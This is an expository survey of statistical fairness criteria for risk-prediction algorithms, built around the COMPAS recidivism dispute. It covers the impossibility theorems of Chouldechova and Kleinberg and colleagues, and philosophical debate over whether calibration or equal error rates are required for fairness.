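Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it predicted equally well for both groups. Of the black defendants it flagged, 63 per cent reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of the white ones. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the tool on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that 75 per cent of high-risk black defendants and 73 per cent of high-risk white defendants reoffended. The figures were 56 and 53 per cent at medium risk, and 35 and 29 per cent at low risk. Black and white defendants with the same risk rating therefore reoffended at roughly the same rate, though the gap was larger at low risk.

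Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. If only a high score counts as a flag, the false positive rates drop to 14 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but black defendants who did not reoffend are then nearly three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, so the disparity remains. Their objection that Northpointe had designed the score for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial, is stronger, but it applies to the county's use of COMPAS as much as to ProPublica's analysis.

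ProPublica's and Northpointe's calculations were both correct. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, and this hardly depended on race. But a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to be flagged anyway, and this depended heavily on race. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica quoted in its reply to Northpointe, said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

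### Defining the criteria

The quantities in this dispute are all fractions calculated from the same table of counts, but they have different groups of people in the denominator.

| Quantity | Calculation | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | false positives ÷ everyone who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | false negatives ÷ everyone who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
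| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true positives ÷ everyone flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Selection rate | everyone flagged ÷ everyone | 59% | 35% |

The denominators of these error rates are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait divided by everyone predicted to have it. That quantity is often called the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus the positive predictive value. In Broward County it was 37 per cent for black defendants and 41 per cent for white ones, so anyone who used it to check ProPublica's charge would find a small disparity in the opposite direction. ProPublica made the same mistake when it answered Northpointe, describing the 45 per cent false positive rate as a share of higher-risk black defendants rather than of black defendants who did not reoffend.

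Each statistical criterion of fairness requires one or more such quantities to be equal across groups. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values, which is roughly what Northpointe claimed for COMPAS. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and COMPAS fails it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the name "equalized odds" and also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who turn out to deserve the good outcome. A lender satisfies equal opportunity if applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, regardless of how the lender treats applicants who would default.

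Calibration within groups applies to scores rather than flags. In each group, 30 per cent of people with a score of 30 per cent should have the trait, and likewise for every other score. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so Chouldechova used a looser version, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. If most flagged people in one group score 5 and most in another score 9, flagged people in the second group will reoffend more often, even though each score means the same in both groups.

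Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity or statistical parity, require the system to pick out the same share of each group. American employment law uses a rough version called the four-fifths rule. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains, the rule treats selecting a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most favoured group as evidence of adverse impact. Hardt and colleagues thought equal selection rates a poor criterion of fairness. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, as long as the percentages matched. And when the groups repay at different rates, even a lender who knew exactly who would repay, and lent only to them, would violate it.

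None of these criteria requires anyone to look inside the model, so people can check them even when a company keeps its formula secret, as Northpointe did. Because the criteria concern the model's results, leaving race out of the questions doesn't settle whether a tool meets them. Other answers, such as those about jobs or neighbourhoods, can carry much of the same information. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists eleven such criteria from the literature, including equal overall error rates and equal ratios of false positive to false negative rates.

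### Why equal predictive value means unequal errors

Suppose a tool makes predictions about two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 25 will. The tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, which is 30 people in A and 15 in B. It also satisfies predictive parity, because 75 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It therefore produces 10 false positives in A and 5 in B.

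Group A has 50 people who will not reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags 10 of them, or 20 per cent. Group B has 75 such people, and the tool wrongly flags 5, or 6.7 per cent. People who will not reoffend are therefore three times as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A, although nobody set a harsher standard for that group. The disparity arises because group A has twice as many reoffenders and twice as many false positives, and those false positives fall on a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

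Chouldechova expressed the relation as an identity that holds for any group and any tool:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends, so p/(1 − p) is the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender. The last factor, 1 − FNR, is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, so the product of these two factors is the number of true positives per non-reoffender. The middle factor is the number of false positives per true positive. Multiplying by it gives the number of false positives per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate. This is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 20 per cent, for group A and 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 6.7 per cent, for group B.

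If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical, and the false positive rates can match only if the base rates do. The exception is a tool whose flags are always right, which makes the middle factor zero. In Chouldechova's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so at least one of COMPAS's error rates had to differ between the groups at any cut-off where it satisfied predictive parity.

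Only part of the gap ProPublica reported was unavoidable under this identity. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, Broward County's base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. A group with a higher base rate will generally have both more false positives and fewer false negatives under a tool that satisfies predictive parity, so on average its members get harsher treatment whether they reoffend or not. Chouldechova worked out how this would affect sentences under a simple policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If those penalties were a year apart, Broward County's error rates would mean that black defendants who were not going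 to reoffend served on average about two and a half months longer than their white counterparts.

A designer who dislikes this can give up one of the equalities. Suppose she keeps predictive parity in the invented example and also requires equal false positive rates. She cannot raise group B's rate to 20 per cent, because 15 false positives would have to come with 45 true ones, and the group has only 25 reoffenders. She can lower group A's rate to 6.7 per cent, but then the tool misses 40 of the group's 50 reoffenders. Chouldechova calculated that the same change in Broward County would have required COMPAS to miss around 70 per cent of black reoffenders to bring their group's false positive rate down to the white group's.

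She can instead give up predictive parity and make both error rates equal. If the tool still caught 60 per cent of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of everyone else in both groups, it would flag 15 reoffenders and 15 other people in group B. A flag would then mean a 75 per cent chance of reoffending in group A and a 50 per cent chance in group B. This solution is wasteful because it wrongly flags ten more people in group B without wrongly flagging any fewer in group A. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the equal error rates that minimise the overall loss from errors by applying a different threshold to each group's existing scores, sometimes with a random element. But a judge who knows how the tool works would then have a reason to take a flag more seriously for members of group A, a kind of unequal treatment that predictive parity would have prevented.

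### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns flags, and one might suspect that the trouble comes from squeezing a range of risks into yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They considered scores that estimate a probability, and three conditions on them:

- Calibration within groups, as defined above.
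- Balance for the positive class: people who have the trait get the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the trait get the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions apply the idea of equal false negative and false positive rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no scoring method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

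The proof is short enough to follow with groups A and B. If scores are calibrated, then among the people with a 30 per cent score, 30 per cent will reoffend, so their scores (counting each as 0.3) add up to the number of reoffenders among them. The same is true at every other score. Group A's scores must therefore add up to 50 and group B's to 25. Let y be the average score of people who will reoffend and x the average score of people who won't. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, which gives two equations:

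50x + 50y = 50

75x + 25y = 25

The first equation gives x = 1 − y, and the second gives x = (1 − y)/3. Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means that prediction is perfect: every reoffender gets a score of 100 per cent and everyone else gets zero. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many values of x and y would satisfy them.

The two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, are narrower than they sound. Perfect prediction requires data that determine who will reoffend, and ProPublica found that COMPAS was right about 61 per cent of the time. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everybody the base rate as their score, but a judge cannot use that score to tell defendants apart. The base rates must also be equal in the world, not only in the data. *When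 Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports work by Sariola and colleagues, who found that resampling hiring data to equalise the base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures. When they measured again with data from an audit study, a disparity of about 10 per cent remained.

Equal selection rates can also conflict with equal error rates and with calibration. A group's selection rate is the average of the rates at which the system flags reoffenders and everyone else, weighted by their shares of the group. If those two rates are the same across two groups but the groups contain different proportions of reoffenders, the selection rates can match only if the system flags reoffenders exactly as often as everyone else. Such a system does no better than choosing at random, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026)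 concludes. Calibration conflicts with equal selection more directly, because a group's calibrated scores average out to its base rate, the proportion who reoffend, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites Barocas and colleagues for the general statement that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ.

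### What the theorems leave open

Kleinberg and colleagues made no assumption about how the predictions are made, so these results apply equally to a judge who estimates risks by intuition and to a computer. A court that dropped COMPAS because of its unequal error rates would still face the conflict after going back to human judgment, and the conflict would be harder to measure.

The impossibility results also concern exact or nearly exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But a society might tolerate moderate inequalities, and Chouldechova found that letting predictive values differ even slightly allows a wide range of error rates. If black defendants in Broward County had faced the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, 70 per cent of the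 black defendants flagged would have reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of the white ones. We cannot prove mathematically whether this 11-point gap in reoffending among flagged defendants is better or worse than a 21-point gap in false positive rates.

The theorems also take the recorded outcomes as given. ProPublica's table counts arrests rather than the crimes that courts care about, and Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police had solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Suppose that in the invented example 50 people in each group really reoffend, but police catch all of them in group A and only half in group B. The recorded base rates will be 50 and 25 per cent, even though the true rates are equal. The tool will appear to miss 40 per cent of reoffenders in each group, although in group B it really misses between 60 and 70 per cent.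 Even with perfect records, the table would not show why people reoffended or why the tool flagged them. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can differ in their underlying causes, in ways that might affect whether people think them fair, and still produce identical statistics, so no criterion calculated from the table alone can tell them apart.

Many writers nevertheless call these results "the impossibility of fairness". Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, objected that this mistakes "the map for the territory". It is impossible to equalise three particular statistics together, but fairness may not consist in equalising any of them. All three compare groups, so a tool that was wrong about half of everybody could have equal error rates and still give each person a legitimate complaint. Green and Hu also worried that the word "impossible" would lead developers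 to think that some unfairness is inevitable and that any choice among the criteria is as good as another, when the theorems show only that there are no easy answers. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argued for replacing this formal approach with a "substantive" one.

As their objection shows, the theorems imply that fair prediction is impossible only if fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates. Someone who thinks it requires only one of them can accept the proofs and still call a tool fair. But a court that uses risk scores still has to choose a threshold, and if the base rates differ, at least one of these statistics will be unequal across groups wherever the court sets it.

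## Whether the statistical criteria capture fairness

People who disagree about what fairness requires usually agree that it involves treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to this maxim, so it does not settle the dispute. For ProPublica, the like cases are a black defendant and a white defendant who do not reoffend, and COMPAS was more likely to wrongly flag the black defendant. For Northpointe, the like cases are two defendants with the same score, which predicts equally well what each of them will do.

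Anyone who applies the maxim must therefore decide which similarities matter, and the recorded facts may not be enough to settle this. *Proceed with caution*, by Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, argues that whether two cases are truly similar depends partly on the injustice behind them. Two defendants with three arrests each may not be alike if one of them lives where the police stop everybody. Most philosophers who write about the criteria start with the narrower question of whether a predictor must satisfy any of them to be fair.

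### People, coins and rooms

Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that ten of his eleven criteria are not necessary for fairness. He has one kind of unfairness in mind, being unfair to someone in virtue of her membership in a group. An interviewer who marks a candidate down for poor eye contact may treat him unfairly, but not because of his race or sex. Hedden is also judging predictions rather than the decisions people make with them. His argument has three premises:

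1. If a criterion is a necessary condition of fairness, no perfectly fair predictor violates it.
2. A predictor that reads off the known bias of each person's coin is perfectly fair.
3. That predictor can violate every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.

In Hedden's example, each person receives a coin at random and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labelled with its bias, the chance that it will land heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as her risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

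| Room | Coin label | People | Prediction | Landed heads | Landed tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

Ten of the 20 people in each room turn out to be heads people, so the base rates are equal. Almost everything else differs.

| Quantity | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
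| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Overall error rate | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Selection rate | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to call. A coin labelled 0.6 lands tails four times in ten, whoever is predicting. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates depend on how far people lie from the threshold, as well as on whether everyone faces the same one. The criteria fail in this example even though the base rates are equal, whereas the impossibility theorems had suggested that unequal base rates were the source of the problem.

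Someone might object that the predictor is fair only because nothing depends on it. Hedden answers that anyone who says this has already conceded that the predictor is fair, and that if the problem arises when people act on a prediction, it is more natural to call the action unfair. He also thinks that beliefs may be objectionable in themselves. In 1995 a woman at a Washington club mistook the black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner there, for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers would say that her belief would have wronged him even if she had kept it to herself.

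In his last reply, he adds stakes to the example. Suppose everyone the predictor labels a heads person wins a prize. Heads people in room B then miss out on it four times as often as those in room A. They have had bad luck with their coins, but nobody has treated them worse because of their room.

### Predicting one person from others

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that the coin predictor is fair but deny that we can learn much about COMPAS from it. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but nobody can release a defendant a thousand times and count how often he reoffends, so the makers of a risk tool have to study other people who resemble him.

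Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. They imagine two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium from her own accident record, and the other from the records of people of her age and sex. The second insurer's customer can complain that she is paying for how other people drive. Her complaint relies on a principle that several philosophers defend, that we should treat people as individuals. Other considerations can outweigh this principle. For example, a doctor in an emergency should use statistics about other patients if they improve this patient's chances.

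If predicting from other people's data needs a justification, the justification may come with conditions. One condition might be that the harm of mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and equalized odds might be the way to express it. Viganò and colleagues argue only that Hedden has not ruled this out. They give the example of someone who says that only blue whales are healthy. Finding a healthy red whale of the alpha kind shows that blueness is not necessary for health in whales generally, but it may still be necessary for whales of the beta kind. Similarly, equalized odds could be unnecessary for the fairness of Hedden's predictor but necessary for the fairness of predictors like COMPAS.

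The logic is sound, but one can easily build a version of Hedden's case that belongs to the second kind. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher imagines a factory that makes coins in batches, with every coin in a batch having the same bias. Someone labels each new coin after watching flips of others from its batch. The labels are now based on how other people's coins behave, yet the predictor seems as fair as before.

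Hedden had also given a version of the example without coins, in which an algorithm predicts real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and its scores match the true probabilities. If borrowers are randomly divided between two rooms, any such algorithm may have different error rates in each room, but it is not unfair to anyone because of the room they are in. This holds even if the algorithm learned from other borrowers, and even if past injustice explains why some borrowers are poor.

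It is also unclear how equal error rates would address the complaint that Viganò and colleagues started from. If a driver objects to paying for other people's accidents, her objection still stands when the insurer is wrong about men as often as about women.

### Groups that are not rooms

Hedden admits that his rooms are unlike races or sexes. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being in room B does not affect how a coin lands. He thinks this does not matter, because even one fair predictor that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require that criterion.

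Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, agree that the coin predictor does no injustice, but they think this is because the example leaves out everything that makes unequal performance unjust. The gap between the rooms has an innocent statistical explanation, neither room has a history of disadvantage, and nothing is at stake. If the same people play repeatedly for real benefits and burdens, the gap starts to look more unfair, and even more so if room B was already disadvantaged. They conclude that we cannot expect conclusions about fairness drawn from an example without these features to hold in cases that have them.

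Their own principle is that a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They mention exam-monitoring software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras. The makers could have done better, and the reason they did not is part of the injustice. The principle differs from all eleven criteria because it compares a model with the alternatives its makers could have built. Unequal error rates do not violate it if they are unavoidable. To apply it to COMPAS, we would have to know whether Northpointe could have predicted black defendants' behaviour better, which ProPublica's table of results cannot show.

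Hedden and his critics disagree less than they first seem to. His example shows that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness between groups of every kind. As in the whale example, they might still be necessary for some groups, namely those with a history of injustice. But there are also counterexamples with real groups. Fleisher describes a case by the philosopher Clinton Castro, in which officials use a risk score to decide which defendants on bail get free anger management counselling. More men than women commit violent offences on bail, so harmless men are more likely than harmless women to get a high score and a voucher they did not need. This higher false positive rate gives them no grounds for complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that COMPAS's extra false positives among black inmates seem unfair if a flag means prison but not if it means helpful services.

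A requirement of equal error rates would therefore have to be limited to certain groups and certain uses. Hedden would say that such a requirement concerns decisions rather than predictions. He draws an analogy with charging drivers a fee to enter a crowded city. The fee burdens the poor most, but a government can cut their taxes instead of adding exemptions to the fee. Similarly, a county could keep an accurate predictor and change its bail policy. He grants that this may be politically impossible, and that people who design predictors often control nothing else. In some of these cases, he thinks, they have good reason to modify or abandon a fair predictor because of its effects.

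### What calibration guarantees

Calibration is the only criterion that Hedden's example does not rule out. He supports it on the grounds that a score should mean the same thing for every group, so that a judge doesn't need to know a defendant's race or sex to interpret it.

Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration cannot provide this, because everybody belongs to many groups. She imagines a tool that gives the same score, 8, to people in eight equally large groups. The table shows how many people in each group turn out to have the predicted trait.

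| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among black people with an 8, 80 per cent have the trait, and the same is true of white people, of 35-year-olds and of 20-year-olds. The tool is therefore calibrated by race and by age. But 92.5 per cent of the men with an 8 have the trait, compared with 67.5 per cent of the women. Emily, who is white, female and 20, has an 8. Her risk is 80 per cent if we think of her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5 per cent as a woman, and 70 per cent as a 20-year-old white woman.

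A person belongs to many classes in which the predicted outcome occurs at different frequencies, and we need a reason to treat one of those frequencies as her own probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A judge can use calibration by race to interpret a defendant's score only if race is the right class for her and for everyone else. Engineers can calibrate a tool within more and more groups, but an imperfect tool can never be calibrated within all of them, because the people it gets wrong also form a group. A judge who knew the right class for each defendant could look up the risk directly and would not need the reassurance of calibration.

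Hedden could reply that calibration concerns averages, and requires only that the average woman with an 8 be as risky as the average man with an 8, even if this settles nothing about Emily. Hu thinks this is little comfort to Emily, since she is not the average member of any group. Hedden could also say that he only meant to exclude unfairness in virtue of a particular group membership. Hu answers that a judge who acts on Emily's score alone is no more treating her as a woman than as a white person or a 20-year-old, and that no statistic can show which group membership was the basis for someone's treatment.

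These objections weaken the case for calibration but not Hedden's rejection of the other ten criteria. If anything, they support that rejection, since error rates are also averages over groups. Hedden said only that calibration was "perhaps" necessary for fairness and probably not sufficient.

Hedden also saw that calibration can conflict with blindness, the popular idea that a fair predictor should not use information about which group people belong to. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a bias of 0.1 and every coin in room B has a bias of 0.3. We can then give calibrated scores only by using the room each coin is in. In such a case, Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness rather than calibration.

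Fleisher thinks calibration is not necessary for fairness either. In his example, a city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint, which can poison children. Treatment is cheap and missing a house may be disastrous, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. The scores are not calibrated, yet the city has treated nobody unfairly. A defender of calibration could answer that these scores are decisions to treat every house, not estimates of risk. That seems partly right, but it means that whether the example counts against calibration depends on where we draw the line between a prediction and a decision.

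### Accuracy, cost and care

Benjamin Eva proposes an alternative, base rate tracking, which compares groups' average scores. If 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another will default, their average scores should also differ by 10 percentage points. Eva thinks it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier, or as differing in risk when they don't. Calibrated scores always meet this standard because each group's scores average out to its base rate, so Eva requires less than Hedden does.

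Hu examines the example Eva uses to argue that calibration is too strict a requirement. An insurer scores drivers by their credit record alone. Those with good credit get a score of 5 per cent, and those with bad credit get 10 per cent. Among old drivers, 2.5 per cent of those with good credit have an accident, compared with 5 per cent of those with bad credit. Among young drivers, 3.75 per cent have an accident, whatever their credit. If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score, so the insurer satisfies base rate tracking. It violates calibration, because young drivers with a score of 5 per cent are more likely to have an accident than old drivers with that score, and young drivers with a score of 10 per cent are less likely to. Eva thinks these errors offset each other and that the insurer is fair to both age groups.

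Hu doubts it. A young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of a young driver with good credit, even though credit predicts nothing about either of them. It doesn't help her that other young drivers get scores that are too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia also questions Eva's starting point. Airports scan everyone's bags, though some passengers are more likely than others to carry a weapon, and many people think this is fair precisely because it ignores that difference.

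Other philosophers start from the harm that mistakes do. According to the encyclopedia, Robert Long holds that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of error for each group. If poor defendants would lose their jobs after a week in jail and richer ones would lose very little, a court should require a higher risk score before detaining the poor ones. Long does not conclude that false positive rates should be equal. A county could equalise them by raising white defendants' scores so that it jailed more harmless white people, which would not help the black defendants it was already jailing by mistake.

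Deborah Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives because it may reveal how someone weighs the two kinds of error. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged about three black defendants for every two black reoffenders it missed, and about three white defendants for every four white reoffenders it missed. This suggests that someone minded wrongly flagging white people more, but the ratio also depends on the base rates, so Hellman treats a difference as a sign of unfairness and not as unfairness itself. Hedden's rooms show that the ratio can be unreliable even when base rates are equal. The predictor uses the same threshold in both rooms, yet it makes three false positives and one false negative in room A, and four of each in room B.

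Babic and Johnson King, in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (2025), explain why such a ratio might matter morally. They hold that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to those in another, rather than on the outcomes for each group. They draw on P. F. Strawson's idea that we resent people who fail to show us the good will they owe us. Suppose a sheriff will accept five wrongly jailed black defendants, but only two wrongly jailed white ones, to prevent the same crime. The black defendants can resent him for that, whatever the error rates are. Like Hellman, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in error ratios as prima facie evidence of unfairness. On this view, the complaint is against the sheriff and not against COMPAS, because COMPAS has no concern for anyone.

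Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, thinks the search for a single criterion is a mistake because predictions and decisions raise separate problems. Predictions are meant to be accurate, and they are biased if they contain systematic errors about a particular group. Decisions distribute something, such as loans or liberty, and they can conflict with principles of distributive justice even when the predictions are excellent. If a bank underestimates how often immigrants repay, better data might fix its predictions. But better data would not help if a bank predicted repayment perfectly and still lent nothing in poor districts, which may be an unjust way to distribute loans.

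This division fits Hedden's view, but people disagree about whether fairness applies to the prediction at all. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) argue that a prediction model cannot by itself be the reason for unfairness, which comes from how people use the model in a particular context. Lazar and Stone hold that a model can be unjust whatever anyone does with it. They worry that it is circular to judge a prediction by the decisions it supports and then justify those decisions by the prediction.

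### Criteria as evidence

Hedden asks whether the criteria are constitutive of fairness, meaning that violating one is itself unfair or guarantees unfairness. Hellman treats a violation of her own criterion as evidence of unfairness. Hedden allows that violations of the other criteria may also be evidence, for example that a tool relies on race or a proxy for it.

Fleisher extends this reading to all the criteria. A violated criterion can be evidence that a system is unfair without being necessary or sufficient for unfairness, just as fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against a suspect even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person can have touched the weapon. An auditor works out which moral considerations matter in the setting and what she knows about its causes, then asks what results she would expect from a fair system. If the actual results differ, she has a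 reason to investigate, and what she finds may strengthen or remove her suspicion. For example, she may learn that a college's scores are miscalibrated by race because the college is deliberately making up for past exclusion, which Fleisher considers fair.

This also explains how criteria that cannot be satisfied together can all be useful, since there is often evidence both for and against a conclusion. Fleisher takes COMPAS's calibration as some evidence that it is fair, but he thinks its unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence that it is unfair, because they show which group suffers more needless detention. He adds that if the two criteria conflict because arrest rates differ by race, that difference is itself evidence of injustice in society.

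Forcing a system to satisfy a criterion is risky on the evidential reading. An engineer who raises white defendants' scores until the false positive rates match has changed the evidence without changing how fair the system is. Fleisher calls this "news management".

Some philosophers keep the criteria as strict conditions but vary them by context. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of traits such as race. Which criterion applies then depends on what justifies unequal outcomes in that setting. If a school gives cash to pupils who would otherwise drop out, need justifies the payment, so the error rates should be equal for black and white pupils. Fleisher replies that the school might fairly direct extra money to black pupils to redress past wrongs, or pay everybody.

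Fleisher can explain such cases easily, but an auditor needs a view of what fairness is to say how strong the evidence is, and he deliberately leaves that open. Two auditors with different views could look at the same error rates and disagree about whether there is anything to investigate, though they would be disagreeing about fairness and not about which formula defines it. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) discusses two algorithms that seem morally different even though both produce false identifications and needless police stops that fall disproportionately on minorities. If that judgment is right, we must be objecting to something besides the distribution of errors.

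### From algorithms to human judges

The criteria apply to human predictions too, so if unequal error rates do not make an algorithm unfair, it seems they do not make a human judge unfair either. Suppose a judge detains harmless young defendants twice as often as harmless old ones. We cannot tell from her error rates alone whether she is prejudiced against the young or is applying the same careful standard to both groups when the behaviour of the young is harder to predict.

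We can accept this and still complain about judges, because many such complaints don't depend on error rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a study by Alex Albright of judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores and could overrule them. The judges imposed cash bail against the recommendation more often for black defendants than for white ones. This complaint compares defendants with the same recommendation, so it uses Northpointe's idea of a like case rather than ProPublica's. It is not conclusive, since the judges may have known things that the score left out.

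We can also reason from people to algorithms. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that, in hiring, we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. It is hard to see why algorithms should differ in this respect, so calibration is not necessary for algorithms to be fair either.

Suppose a manager rates applicants out of ten. Nine in ten of the local applicants she rates 8 do well in the job, but only eight in ten of the foreign applicants she rates 8 do. She asks everyone the same questions, and the difference arises only because she has had less practice at reading foreign references. Most of us would say she should learn to read them better, but few would call her unfair to the local applicants. We would judge her differently if she had underrated the local applicants out of dislike. But one fair manager whose ratings are not calibrated is enough for the argument,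 just as one fair predictor was enough for Hedden's. Loi and Heitz (2022) reach a similar result in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, where they analyse one case in which violating calibration implies unfairness and another in which it does not.

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* concludes from the hiring argument that if calibration is not a requirement of fairness, we should be open in principle to adjusting an algorithm's results afterwards to counteract unequal false positive rates. This may leave its scores meaning different things for different groups. Software is much easier to adjust in this way than a judge is. A county can change a threshold for thousands of defendants in an afternoon, while a judge who hears that her errors are unequal may not know what to do differently. So even if the same standard of fairness applies to both, the county may have more reason to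 act on what it learns about the algorithm.

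## Whether fairness belongs to the algorithm or the institution

A county that adjusts its risk tool until the error rates match across groups may still jail people for crimes they have not committed. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. A defendant could still object that the state should not detain people based on a forecast, or that he had no way to challenge his score. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, takes no side on these objections, but he thinks the study of disparities has drawn attention away from them.

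Narayanan thinks that judging an algorithm fair or unfair by its statistics is effectively a category error, meaning that it describes something in terms that cannot apply to that kind of thing. What happens to a defendant depends on the whole decision system, including the officials who follow or overrule the score, the rules for appeals and the society around them. He cites a study of Kentucky, where white defendants gained more than black ones after judges began using risk scores to set bail. An audit of the scores alone would have missed the reason, which was that judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within any one county, both groups gained about equally.

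### Why equal statistics may not help

Narayanan argues that looking for discrimination often fails to prevent harm, partly because a disparity may be a symptom of an institution that does not work. Some employers score job applicants on recorded video answers, or on games that measure how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a video-analysis tool, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf.

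A hiring tool that scored applicants at random would pass an audit for equal selection rates. Applicants would still have to perform for a machine that could not predict who would do the job well, which Narayanan considers demeaning. Employers use these tools mainly for retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. The burden therefore falls on people with lower incomes, and the usual fairness criteria do not measure it because they compare people within a single system. Narayanan calls fixing the tool's disparities "a bandage for a bandage" because he suspects that employers buy the tools to make up for ordinary interviews, which don't work well either.

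Another reason is that people may have no way to contest a decision. Governments have accused people of welfare fraud on the basis of flawed data, without letting them appeal. Equal error rates would spread the false accusations evenly across groups, but the accused still couldn't contest them. Narayanan finds that organisations fix disparities more readily than they provide appeals, because appeals require staff and automation was meant to reduce staffing.

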